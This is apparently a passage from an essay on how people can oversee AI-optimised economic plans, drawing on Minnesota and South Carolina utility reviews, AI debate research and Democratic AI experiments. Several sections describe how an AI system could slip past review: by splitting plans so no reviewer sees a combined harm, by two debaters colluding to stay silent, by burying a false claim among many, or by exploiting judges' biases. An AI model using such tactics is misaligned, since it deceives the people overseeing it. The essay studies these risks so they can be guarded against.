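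*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that researchers still don't know in general which tasks they can usefully divide, and warns that subtasks can lose the context that made them meaningful.

### Who draws the boundaries

*Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of how language models break up problems, distinguishes divisions that people design from those a model helps to make. People can design good divisions for familiar processes and build in checks for a model's known weaknesses, but a fixed division may not suit an unusual case. An optimiser could adapt the division to each new plan. This would help an agency with hundreds of plans to review, but it would also let the optimiser influence what each reviewer sees.

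Suppose three paper mills each discharge 4 tonnes of waste a year into a lake that can absorb 10. A reviewer responsible for all three would see a total of 12 tonnes and reject the plan. If each mill were in a different part of the plan, with its own reviewer, each reviewer would compare 4 tonnes with the lake's limit of 10 and approve.

An optimiser could put the mills in different parts of the plan even if hiding the pollution is not its objective. If the agency sets it to choose the boundaries that lead to the fewest refusals, that objective will favour separating them. Setting it to cut as few connections as possible may not prevent this, because it can count only the connections in its model. If the model leaves out the lake, it contains no connection between the mills, and the objective gives no advantage to keeping them together.

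An agency can reduce this danger by fixing the boundaries before the optimiser runs. But the people who draw the boundaries might still separate the mills, for example because different ministries own them. A stronger safeguard is to divide the plan twice, once by industry and once by place. Reviewers for different industries might each see one mill, but the reviewer for the lake's district would see all three. That reviewer would also notice if two neighbouring depots were both due to close in March. Reviewing the plan both ways could nearly double the cost of review, so an agency might do it only for plans that could cause serious damage.

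### When division works

Division is most likely to work when the links between parts are weak. Dantzig and Wolfe distinguish constraints that concern only one part from those that connect several. If only a few constraints connect the parts, the centre can check each one properly. Twenty parts form 190 pairs, but if each part is linked to three others, the centre has only 30 links to examine.

An agency can measure how closely the parts of its model are linked by changing one part and running the optimiser again. If a 10% cut in one sector's output barely changes the plan for the others, reviewing the sectors separately is fairly safe. If the cut changes the plan for most of them, as a change in steel did in Soviet planning, separate reviewers may approve parts that don't fit together. This test can't find links that the model leaves out. In Sierra Leone's plan, for example, the main link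 between clinics is the national stock, which is easy to add up. But when a small clinic closes, its patients also travel to a larger one, which raises demand there.

Somebody also has to be responsible for the links between the parts. In nearly all the methods Kornai knew, information travelled only between the centre and the sectors, though in one the sectors also exchanged information with each other. Under the usual arrangement, the managers of the two depots would never hear about each other's closures. Mitchell and colleagues describe similar failures in groups of AI agents, where one agent doesn't pass on information that another needs, or doesn't ask for information it needs itself.

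The person responsible for the links should ask the reviewer of each part what that part relies on others to do. In the depot example, each reviewer would answer that the neighbouring depot had to stay open in March. The person should also ask who outside the plan gains or loses, because the people living near A's furnaces belong to neither sector and have no reviewer. Whoever is responsible for the links needs the authority to stop a plan that every other reviewer has passed. An auditor can test whether they are doing the job by planting a fault that appears only when two parts are considered together, such as the closure of both depots.

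## Having opponents attack the plan before approval

In an adversarial review, a party that wants a plan to fail attacks it before anyone approves it. Such a party has a reason to look for faults that reviewers can miss when each checks only one part of the plan. State regulators in the United States already review electricity companies' computed plans this way, and AI researchers have proposed using AI systems as the attackers.

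### The gas plant in Xcel's plan

In Minnesota, a large electricity company must regularly file a plan for meeting its customers' demand over about 15 years. The company uses optimising software to choose which power stations to build and close, and the state's Public Utilities Commission must approve, reject or modify the plan. The commissioners can take years to decide, whereas PJM's dispatchers have two minutes to choose a solution.

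In July 2019, Xcel Energy filed a plan for 2020 to 2034 that included a large new gas-fired power station near the town of Becker. Xcel revised the plan in June 2020 and June 2021, and the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission ruled on it in February 2022, 31 months after the first filing. The commission's *Order Approving Plan with Modifications and Establishing Requirements for Future Filings* (2022) records that four parties offered rival plans: the state's Department of Commerce, a consumer group, the Sierra Club and a coalition of other environmental organisations.

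The Sierra Club hired four outside experts, who ran the same modelling software as Xcel. According to the Sierra Club's *Initial Comments* (2021), Xcel had "hardwired" the 800-megawatt gas plant into every run, so the optimiser could not leave it out. When the experts removed that requirement and changed other assumptions they thought unreasonable, the software's plan included no new gas plants. They calculated that building the plant would cost customers an extra $200 million.

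The Department of Commerce made a simpler comparison by rerunning its own cheapest plan without the gas plant. The Sierra Club's *Reply Comments* (2021) report that removing the plant saved $205 million in the department's main case and an average of $289 million across the 24 cases it modelled.

Xcel dropped the plant from its plan in June 2021. The Commission agreed and found nothing in the record to justify charging customers for the plant. It also put off a decision on two smaller gas plants.

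A commissioner could follow this attack without understanding the optimiser. The software could not leave out the gas plant, and the plan became cheaper without it. An optimality certificate would not have exposed the problem, because a plan can be the cheapest of all plans that include a gas plant and still cost more than a plan without one.

The opponents may not deserve all the credit. The Commission had already declined to approve the plant outright when it reviewed Xcel's previous plan, and Xcel made its last revision with a newer version of the software, which modelled wind and solar power better. But the criticism probably mattered, because according to the order, Xcel designed each revision partly to answer concerns about the one before.

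The commissioners did not always follow the opponents' modeling. The Sierra Club and the department both found that keeping the Monticello nuclear plant open for another ten years would cost customers more than closing it, but the Commission let Xcel pursue the extension, which needed a separate approval.

Xcel, the environmental coalition and several unions eventually agreed on a common version of the plan, which the Commission adopted with changes. A deal like this can improve a plan, but it also means some of the best-equipped critics stop attacking it. In this case, the attorney general's office and a group of large industrial customers continued to attack it, objecting that Xcel had not provided adequate cost figures for two proposed transmission lines. The Commission let Xcel seek permits for the lines but required it to explain how it would collect cost estimates from developers.

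Much the same happened with Xcel's next plan. Energy Futures Group and Applied Economics Clinic (2024), two consultancies working for the environmental coalition, corrected what they thought was wrong in Xcel's model database and reran the model. The Commission approved another settlement in February 2025. Fresh Energy's *Regulators approve more renewables in Xcel Energy’s final long-range plan* credits the coalition's analysis with reducing six proposed gas plants to one, but Fresh Energy belongs to the coalition. The Star Tribune's *Xcel says it will meet carbon-free law by 2035* reports that the original proposal included at least two gas plants in the near term, but it too reports that Xcel changed its plan in a deal with its critics.

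### A faster rejection in South Carolina

South Carolina's regulator rejected a plan from Dominion Energy in December 2020, about two months after the hearings. The Sierra Club (2020), which opposed the plan, reports that the commissioners heard 12 witnesses over three days and found serious problems, including with Dominion's forecasts of demand and fuel prices.

Some of the faults were options that Dominion had left out of its model, so the optimiser could not select them, as with Xcel's gas plant. According to Utility Dive, a trade publication, the model contained no new renewable energy before 2026, and the regulator told Dominion to consider closing coal plants before 2028.

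The regulator gave Dominion 60 days to submit a new plan. S&P Global (2021) reports that the cheapest option in the new version would end coal burning in the state by 2030. Utility Dive reports that the regulator later in 2021 accepted the revised plan, which called for closing the company's coal plants within the decade.

Opponents rarely get a plan rejected outright, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *South Carolina PSC Courageously REJECTS Dominion IRP* (2020). When South Carolina's regulator rejected Dominion's plan, the state had just passed a law strengthening these reviews, and four of the seven commissioners were new. The same regulator approved another Dominion plan, which included a large new gas plant, by six votes to one. In *Commission approves Dominion Energy plans to double down on fossil fuels*, the Southern Environmental Law Center complains that the regulator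 made none of the changes that opponents or the public had asked for, although 35 members of the public had spoken at a hearing. The vote alone doesn't show whether the regulator ignored good arguments or correctly rejected weak ones.

### What opponents need

Even in Minnesota, the opponents could not test everything. The Sierra Club wanted to know whether closing Xcel's coal plants even earlier would save money. Testing this required two modelling programs, and the Sierra Club had access to only one. The Department of Commerce had both but did not run the test. The Sierra Club's experts also noticed that the software was counting some energy savings twice. They did not correct the error because they lacked time and money and believed it did not affect their comparison of costs.

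The public versions of the Sierra Club's filings black out figures that Xcel considered trade secrets, including the gas plant's predicted emissions in 2030. The Sierra Club's experts could use these figures, but a scientist or journalist who read the public versions could not check them.

Having a model doesn't help opponents much if it is the wrong one. In Kentucky, an expert for opponents of a plan by utilities used a program called PLEXOS to estimate the plan's detailed running costs. Wilson (2023), a witness for the utilities, replied that they had set up PLEXOS only to compare broad options, using simplified figures for fuel use, and had calculated detailed costs with a different program. A commissioner who can't evaluate either program will struggle to tell whether this is a fair objection or an excuse. A regulator could avoid some of these disputes by ordering the company to run the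 opponents' assumptions through its own model.

Adversarial review also produces a lot to read. Many parties in Minnesota complained about the length of the case and the volume of documents. Xcel suggested minimum requirements for rival plans, but the consumer group and most of the environmental groups opposed any change. The Commission pointed out that it already required anyone who proposed a different plan to explain, with figures, why the changes would serve the public. Stricter requirements would have saved the commissioners time, but might have excluded the opponents with the least money.

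### How two AI systems could debate a plan

AI systems could greatly reduce the work needed to oppose a plan. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate, in which two systems argue about an answer and a person decides which is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a program too long for a person to review. One system writes the program and the other attacks it. The debate narrows to one function, then to one step in it, and finally to which version of a software library is in use, a fact the person can look up.

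A debate about an economic plan could go as follows.

1. System A proposes a plan and claims that every district will have enough medicine in March.
2. System B objects that one northern district will run out.
3. A replies that a delivery from the nearest depot will arrive in time.
4. B replies that the depot closes for repairs on 10 March, before the delivery leaves.
5. A claims that the repairs start on 20 March.
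6. The approver phones the depot and asks for the date.

The approver judges one date instead of the whole plan. B can also point out lines that cause trouble only in combination, such as the closures of two neighbouring depots.

A and B can quickly narrow some disputes to a single item. Suppose a plan contains a million deliveries, and A claims they need 2 million litres of fuel in total, but B thinks the total is wrong. Nobody can check every delivery, because judging how much fuel one needs takes somebody who knows the road. A therefore has to state separate totals for the first and second half of the deliveries. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong too. B picks a half it thinks is wrong, A divides that half again, and so on. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single delivery, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million.

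This works only if B can tell which half contains the error and has an incentive to win. Two systems that both benefit from a quick approval could agree not to point out errors. The approver also has to judge the last point correctly, preferably from evidence that neither system controls, such as a phone call to the depot. Finally, the systems have to be able to trace the fault to a claim small enough for a person to judge.

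If B raises no objection, the approver learns only that B found nothing worth raising. This is good evidence for the plan if B usually finds faults when they exist. An auditor can measure how often B does so by deliberately adding faults to plans and counting how many B reports.

### Arguments that are too long to check

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power could settle very complex problems by watching such a debate, but they assumed that the two systems had unlimited computing power. With real systems, A can sometimes protect a false claim by making its argument too complicated. Suppose A supports its plan with 1,000 smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. B may be sure that the argument is wrong somewhere, but if it can attack only one claim, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. Researchers call this the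 obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose naturally in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

One solution, which Jonah Brown-Cohen and others published in 2024, is to make A write out its whole argument in a form that a person could check. B then has something definite to attack, but A has to justify every part of the plan, which makes the debate much less efficient.

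Prover-estimator debate keeps the argument short by giving B a different task. A, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims. B, the estimator, only has to state how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the false one. A then chooses a claim whose probability it disputes and says whether that probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

In the example, B can give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true. If the claims were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be

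$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%,$$

so A has not made its case. To recover, A would have to identify a probability that is wrong, but it knows no more than B about where the false claim is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a similar amount of computing.

The disadvantage is that B can also defeat some sound plans. Suppose each of the 1,000 claims is 99.99% likely to be true, which makes the whole case about 90% likely. If B understates each probability by only 0.09 percentage points, the case appears only 37% likely. An honest prover is therefore guaranteed a way to win only if it can find what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, one that doesn't depend on such small differences.

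Xcel's plan contained both kinds. The Department of Commerce found that small changes in the cost of solar power led to large changes in how much solar the best plan included, so an argument for an exact amount would have been unstable. The argument for closing two of the coal plants was more stable, because closing them saved money in many scenarios. The Commission gave this as a reason for approving the closures.

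Prover-estimator debate is still a mathematical result, and its guarantees depend on how a problem breaks into parts. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. An agency that wants to use the method now would have to test it on its own plans first.

### What the experiments found

The debate experiments of 2023 and 2024 mostly compared debate with "consultancy", in which a judge hears from a single AI system, and debate had some success. The researchers made the single system argue for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that anyone who trusts such a system will do badly, and that more capable systems made the judges less accurate. A real optimiser, however, is usually right, so a useful review method has to do better than accepting the optimiser's answer.

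Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who each answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They could question an OpenAI model from 2023, which answered three of the four correctly. Half the participants first read arguments for both possible answers.

After talking to the model, people answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 75% for the model alone. Those who had read both sides scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when the model was wrong, which is when a reviewer matters most, people who had read both sides were more accurate than the others. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, however.

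This experiment tested only a single exchange of arguments, so it doesn't show what a longer debate would do. But it suggests that any debate would face the problem of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An approver who knows which plan the official optimiser produced may start out believing in that plan. In a second experiment, people who read an AI system's answers and then searched the internet to check them became more confident in the answers, even when these were wrong. An agency could reduce this bias by not telling the approver which side is defending the official plan.

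*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on people who already had strong beliefs. Two AI systems argued about disputed factual claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% among sceptical judges, who had more often been wrong to begin with. AI judges with human-like beliefs did better than the human judges, at 78.5% compared with 70.1%. An agency that used AI judges instead would need some way for a person to evaluate them.

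### When the better debater is wrong

A judge may choose the more skilful side instead of the correct one. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how far AI systems and human debaters could shift people's opinions on British policy questions in text conversations. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, but the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI, they still trailed by 4.1 points.

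The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54 and took about a minute and a half to write. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters.

This matters most if a company defends its plan with an AI system and its opponents have only human experts. If both sides have equally good AI systems, the systems' skill may largely cancel out. A regulator could limit how much each side writes, though that might prevent the company from explaining a complicated plan properly. The experiment measured changes of opinion, not whether people reached the right answer, so it can't show whether such a limit would lead to better decisions.

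In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how presentation affects a verdict. They had AI systems debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. In some debates, one side used a style designed to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. This moved the verdicts of 369 judges towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was defending the right or wrong answer.

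The real effect could be smaller or larger. The 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and Liu and colleagues used only manipulated debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. They also kept the other side's speeches unchanged, whereas a good opponent in a real debate might point out the trick. Presentation is less able to sway approvers if the last point is one they can look up, such as the date a depot closes, than if they have to decide whose account of the whole plan sounds better.

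### What both sides miss

Two systems can debate honestly and still overlook the same fault. This nearly happened among the human experts in Minnesota. The Department of Commerce studied 15 years of Xcel's forecasts and found they had consistently overestimated demand. Forecasts made eight years ahead were off by an average of about 1,100 megawatts, more than the output of the disputed gas plant. The Sierra Club's experts had not examined the forecast and had used it unchanged in their own model.

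The department's analysis had weaknesses too. It included the gas plant in almost every scenario, as Xcel had done, and the Sierra Club thought the department had failed to correct Xcel's treatment of batteries. The opponents did better together because they had different methods and interests. If two opponents each miss 30% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of faults will get past both. If they are copies of the same AI system using the same data, as many as 30% may get past both.

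A second opponent that works differently from the first can help an agency more than one that is slightly better. The agency could choose AI systems from different companies, although these may have been trained on much of the same text. It could also give one of them data from outside the official model, such as clinics' own patient counts.

Some disagreements are about priorities rather than faults in the plan. Suppose one plan treats 1,000 more patients in cities and another treats 800 more in remote villages. A debate can establish whether those numbers are right and who the patients are, but it can't prove that either choice is correct. If the approver expects the debate to produce a winner, the more persuasive side may make what is really a political decision.

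*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studied debates on subjective questions and found that AI systems argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs. The paper presents this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The effect would be reassuring in a dispute about facts if the systems' beliefs were usually true, but in a dispute about values it could give an advantage to whatever the AI system favoured. The approver could limit this by asking the systems to debate only the consequences of each plan, and leaving the choice between plans to someone with the authority to make it.

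### Comparing the plan with a counter-plan

A method that takes less work than debate is to have a second optimiser, with a different objective, produce a counter-plan. The approver then studies only the differences between the two plans.

The Sierra Club's first filing included a table like this, which reduced two 15-year plans to nine rows. Two of the rows were the same for both plans. The commissioners could see at once that the plans would close the coal plants at the same times but differed on gas, nuclear power, batteries and how much solar power to build.

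The example of two clinics that share 100 treatments shows what a counter-plan can reveal. The forecast is 80 patients at the first clinic and 40 at the second, and the original plan turns away as few people as possible. The counter-plan is meant to treat the same share of patients at each clinic without turning away more people in total.

| | First clinic receives | Second clinic receives | Patients turned away |
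|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 80 | 20 | 20, all at the second clinic |
| Counter-plan | 67 | 33 | 13 at the first and 7 at the second |

Both plans turn away 20 people, so both are optimal for the original objective. But the original plan turns away half of the second clinic's patients. An approver who saw only that plan and a valid certificate would not know that a more equal split was possible without turning away more people.

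The differences are easiest to understand when the rival changes one thing at a time. The Department of Commerce's $205 million was the effect of removing one power station from an otherwise similar plan. The Sierra Club also claimed that its full counter-plan would save $2.2 billion, but this figure combined many changes to the plan and its assumptions. A commissioner who doubted one assumption could not tell how much of the saving would remain.

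Two plans can also differ in thousands of lines for no important reason, because many different plans may score almost the same. The agency can ask the rival for the best counter-plan that changes at most, say, 50 lines of the original. At ten minutes each, the approver could study all 50 in a little over eight hours. The limit could rule out a better plan that requires changes throughout, so the agency should also ask for the rival's best score without the limit.

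Both plans can be wrong where they agree. The two clinic plans, for example, rely on the same forecast. If 50 patients come to the first clinic and 70 to the second, the original plan turns away 50 people and the counter-plan 37. An approver could not spot the forecasting error from the table of differences, and might even take the agreement as confirmation. Two similar AI models could cause the same problem if both overlooked a polluted river or misread the same census. To catch such errors, the rival needs its own objective and its own forecast, preferably one made by people who collected their data separately.

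## Approving goals and limits in place of the plan

A person still has to judge the plan itself, even if opponents and counter-plans can expose its faults. Another proposal is that people approve the objective, the constraints and the stopping conditions, and leave the details to the optimiser. In Sierra Leone, an approver would decide whether to minimise the number of patients turned away, how much every clinic must receive, and what should halt the plan, such as a district turning away a third of its patients two weeks in a row. They would no longer have to review up to 74,000 quantities.

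Decisions about goals and limits fit on a page, and people can debate them without knowing any mathematics. One approval can also cover many plans, so a parliament could reasonably spend a month on it. But people can approve a sensible goal and still get a plan that nobody wants.

### Goals that read well

Suppose a hospital has 100 hours of operating time, 100 patients waiting for cataract operations, which take one hour each, and 25 waiting for hip replacements, which take four. If the approver sets the reasonable-sounding goal of treating as many patients as possible, the best plan treats every cataract patient and nobody who needs a new hip. If the approver also requires at least ten hip replacements, the hospital can treat only 70 people. The optimiser may then choose the ten quickest hip operations, which probably means the healthiest patients.

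An approver can find problems like these by trying the goal on a case small enough to judge. That won't reveal a harm missing from the model, such as the polluted river, or show how people will respond to the plan.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, the AI Economist, that optimized for its measure but did not achieve the aim behind it. The system set taxes in a simulated world where artificial people gathered materials and built houses. Its objective was productivity multiplied by equality, and its policy resembled an established theory of optimal taxation. But its marginal tax rates were above 50% at every income level and reached 80% for people on low incomes, which Tacchetti and colleagues think is unlikely to be politically acceptable.

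The policy is less harsh than it sounds because the system shared the revenue equally. Suppose three people earn 10, 20 and 90, and pay 80% on the first 20 and 50% on the rest. They pay 75 in total and get 25 each back, so the lowest earner has 27. But in a large population, a low earner would keep only about 20p of each extra pound. Someone who approved "productivity times equality" would hardly have expected that. Tacchetti and colleagues use the case to show what can happen when simulated people don't behave like real ones, so an approver needs to check how the model predicts behaviour as well as what the goal is.

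Some goals and limits leave less room for surprises. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developed to serve endless economic growth will endanger people and the environment. It recommends satisficing, which means aiming for enough instead of the maximum, and caps on the total use of resources. For example, a hospital could aim for nobody to wait more than six months, although very different plans might achieve that.

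Capping the total use of a resource prevents increases that a limit per product would allow. For example, if a plan halves the coal that each product needs but makes three times as many products, total coal use rises by half. The approver also needs to see any penalties for breaking a limit, since they can affect the result as much as PJM's penalty factor affects electricity prices.

### The Democratic AI experiment

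Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI company, tested whether people could set an AI system's goal by voting (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022). Groups of four played an investment game for real money. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three all received the same number, between 2 and 10. Players could keep their coins or put some into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

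Under equal division, a player who contributes one coin gets only 0.4 back, so everyone is tempted to contribute nothing and still take a share of what the others put in. Other rules create other problems. Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each poorer player contributes all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the table shows how three rules would divide it. The last column gives the share of votes that the AI's rule won against each of these rules in the experiment.

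| Rule for dividing the fund | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 | 66.2% |
| By coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 | 60.8% |
| By share of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 | 54.5% |

Under the last of these rules, the richer player ends the round with 8.9 coins but would have had 10 by contributing nothing.

To design a better rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate people who had played the game. An AI system then tested rules on these simulated players and learned which won the most votes. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. They learned how each rule worked only by playing.

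The AI's rule paid players according to the share of their own coins they had contributed, but returned almost nothing to those who gave less than about half. It beat all three rivals overall, but had no reliable advantage over the strongest one in the most unequal groups. It also won 62.4% of votes against people who had trained for about an hour to divide the fund and earned £2 for every vote they received.

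A second AI system was also trained to win votes, but on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, it gave most of the fund to the three poorer ones. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. 57.2% of participants preferred the original AI's rule.

Voting worked in this game partly because people had experienced the results. A minister who approves a goal on paper has much less information, and a country can't easily try two economic plans and vote on which to repeat. A majority can also vote for a plan that harms a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective.

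The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) rejects "AI government", in which machines make policy without human intervention, and says that human policy makers should "remain the final arbiters" of whether a new rule is safe, viable, fair or effective. To make the AI's rule easier to judge, the researchers gave the AI no memory of earlier rounds, which kept the rule simple enough to draw as a chart.

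### Later work and a simpler rule

Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later method that starts with a random rule and improves it through about seven cycles of human votes. The final rule was more popular than strong human-designed rules. However, researchers no longer need to choose the rival rules, and the preprint had listed that choice as one of the ways people kept control.

A 2025 study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, used a harder game. A planner divided a shared pool among four players, who decided how much to put back, and the game collapsed if the pool ran out. An AI planner trained to maximise the players' total earnings produced about 150% more than the best of the ordinary rules. It excluded players who gave nothing back only briefly, and it shared more equally when the pool was large.

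The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated this behaviour. It paid people almost entirely according to what they had put back until the pool was nearly full, then moved towards equal shares. In one experiment, the rule produced about as much as the AI planner and was more equal. In another, a retrained AI planner did slightly better on its measure, players' earnings, but the players still preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand.

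In at least one of these experiments, the researchers had explained the simple rule to players, which may account for some of its popularity. The result is still encouraging because people got most of the benefit of a complicated plan from a rule they could follow, but it may not carry over to a whole economy. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies a slightly more realistic case, in which each person has a local pool and shares it with neighbours.

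### Making agencies prove that oversight works

Green would have the public consider an earlier decision: whether an agency should use the algorithm at all. Under his proposal, called institutional oversight, the agency would first write a report justifying the algorithm. Some uses would be prohibited no matter how accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the algorithm is reliable and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on human discretion.

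The agency would also have to show that people can oversee the algorithm. It would test this in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would do the job, and plan how to monitor those officials afterwards. The agency could use the algorithm only if the public or an elected body reviewed its report and gave approval. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the city council's approval to use surveillance technology.

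Deciding how to divide medicine between cities and villages requires a lot of discretion. Under Green's criteria, people should make that decision without the algorithm unless research shows that it improves their judgement.

All this takes time. Suppose an optimiser's plan treats 10,000 patients a quarter if it is sound and 6,000 if it is faulty, and one plan in 20 is faulty. The average is 9,800, compared with 9,500 under the agency's old method, so about 900 fewer patients are treated during a nine-month review. Over the next five years, the agency can expect one of its 20 quarterly plans to be faulty, and using the old method that quarter would treat 3,500 more patients. Ignoring sound plans that are wrongly refused, the review is worth the delay if it raises the chance of stopping the faulty plan by about 26 percentage points. The review would be harder to justify for a system that the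 agency will use only once, or in an emergency.

The proposal makes agency leaders and suppliers accountable for choosing the system. Green contrasts this with a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a bad investigation, although he and the suppliers had put the system into use. But public approval might give leaders a new excuse if they can say that the council accepted their report. The report should therefore name who chose the objective, who tested the oversight and who can suspend the system.

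### Making refusal possible

Whatever people approve, they need a practical way to refuse. The most useful preparation is probably a simpler fallback plan, such as last quarter's deliveries adjusted for current stock. Suppose a sound plan would treat 10,000 patients and a faulty one 6,000. If there is no fallback, and refusing delays deliveries so that only 7,000 patients get treatment, the approver should refuse only if the plan has more than a 75% chance of being faulty. With a fallback that treats 9,500, the approver should refuse if that chance is above 12.5%.

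A fallback limits harm only from faults that somebody suspects. It helps little if it shares the fault with the main plan, as when both rely on an outdated census. It may also fail if staff have not practised using it.

An agency can also carry out a plan in stages and measure the results before continuing. This limits the harm from faults that appear quickly, provided the trial includes the places they affect. If a plan would fail in one district out of ten, a trial in three random districts has only a 30% chance of including that district. The agency should decide beforehand which independently measured results would lead it to stop the plan.

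Trials are poor at detecting slow harm. A plan that cuts maintenance may look better for a year because the machines are still running. Other effects appear only at full scale. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that models trained on past behaviour can miss sudden changes in a whole group, such as the jump in telephone ownership once enough people had telephones. A trial in one district could miss them too. A later stage also cannot undo an irreversible step, such as closing a railway line and selling the land.

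Limiting how much any one approval can change protects better against sudden mistakes. If no approval can cut a clinic's delivery by more than 20%, confusing boxes with tablets can't leave the clinic with nothing. But four 20% cuts in a row would reduce its supply by 59%, so the agency also needs a yearly cap. Caps can do harm when circumstances change quickly, because a clinic in an epidemic may need three times its usual delivery. They also offer little protection against small but critical changes, such as closing the only depot that stores a vaccine.

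An agency could start with tight caps and loosen them as evidence accumulates. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray reports that the economist Christian Catalini and colleagues give companies similar advice, which is to scale up automation only as fast as they can trust it. The researchers warn that competition pushes companies to use work they haven't fully checked, and that the risks can build up unnoticed.

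Finally, approvals can expire, which stops an agency from following an old objective or forecast just because nobody has cancelled it. Expiry works only if the fallback takes over automatically, since otherwise officials will feel obliged to renew. Renewal can also become routine, and an optimiser that counts results only up to the expiry date can score better by postponing repairs until afterwards. A plan may also do permanent damage before it expires, so irreversible steps need separate approval, based on more evidence than the rest of the plan.

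### When nobody can evaluate a better plan

If an optimiser's plans clearly beat human plans but nobody has found a way to evaluate them, some people would accept them on their record. In the medicine example, signing is better than using the fallback as long as fewer than 12.5% of plans are faulty. After 23 sound plans in a row, which would take less than six years, an agency could be 95% confident that the fault rate is below that level. Insisting on human plans in the meantime would mean treating fewer patients every quarter.

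A good record is much weaker evidence against rare disasters. If a fault would cost 50,000 patients their treatment, signing makes sense only if fewer than about 1% of plans are faulty. Showing that with the same confidence would take about 300 sound plans in a row, or 75 years. The record would also have to include harms that nobody noticed at the time, and it might not apply to conditions the optimiser had never faced.

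Others would accept a worse plan that people can judge. The simple rule in the common-pool experiments supports this view, because players lost little or nothing by using it. In the medicine example, using the old method would mean treating 300 fewer patients a quarter on average. Accepting that loss makes sense only if people catch more faults in the simpler plan, which an agency can test by planting faults in both. The agency could also study the optimiser's plans for ideas, as the common-pool researchers did when they wrote their simple rule.

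Others would withhold the decision from the machine, however good its record. Koster and colleagues want elected representatives to decide which policies to carry out, and O'Neill and colleagues prefer AI systems that people use as tools over systems that act on their own. Choosing who gets scarce medicine is a political decision, and the people affected may reasonably want it made by someone they can question and vote out. But patients who go untreated because people chose a worse plan than the machine's also have a reasonable complaint.

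A long record may be good enough when an agency can correct a mistaken delivery next quarter. The same record is little evidence about whether to close a hospital permanently, because none of the earlier plans included an irreversible step.
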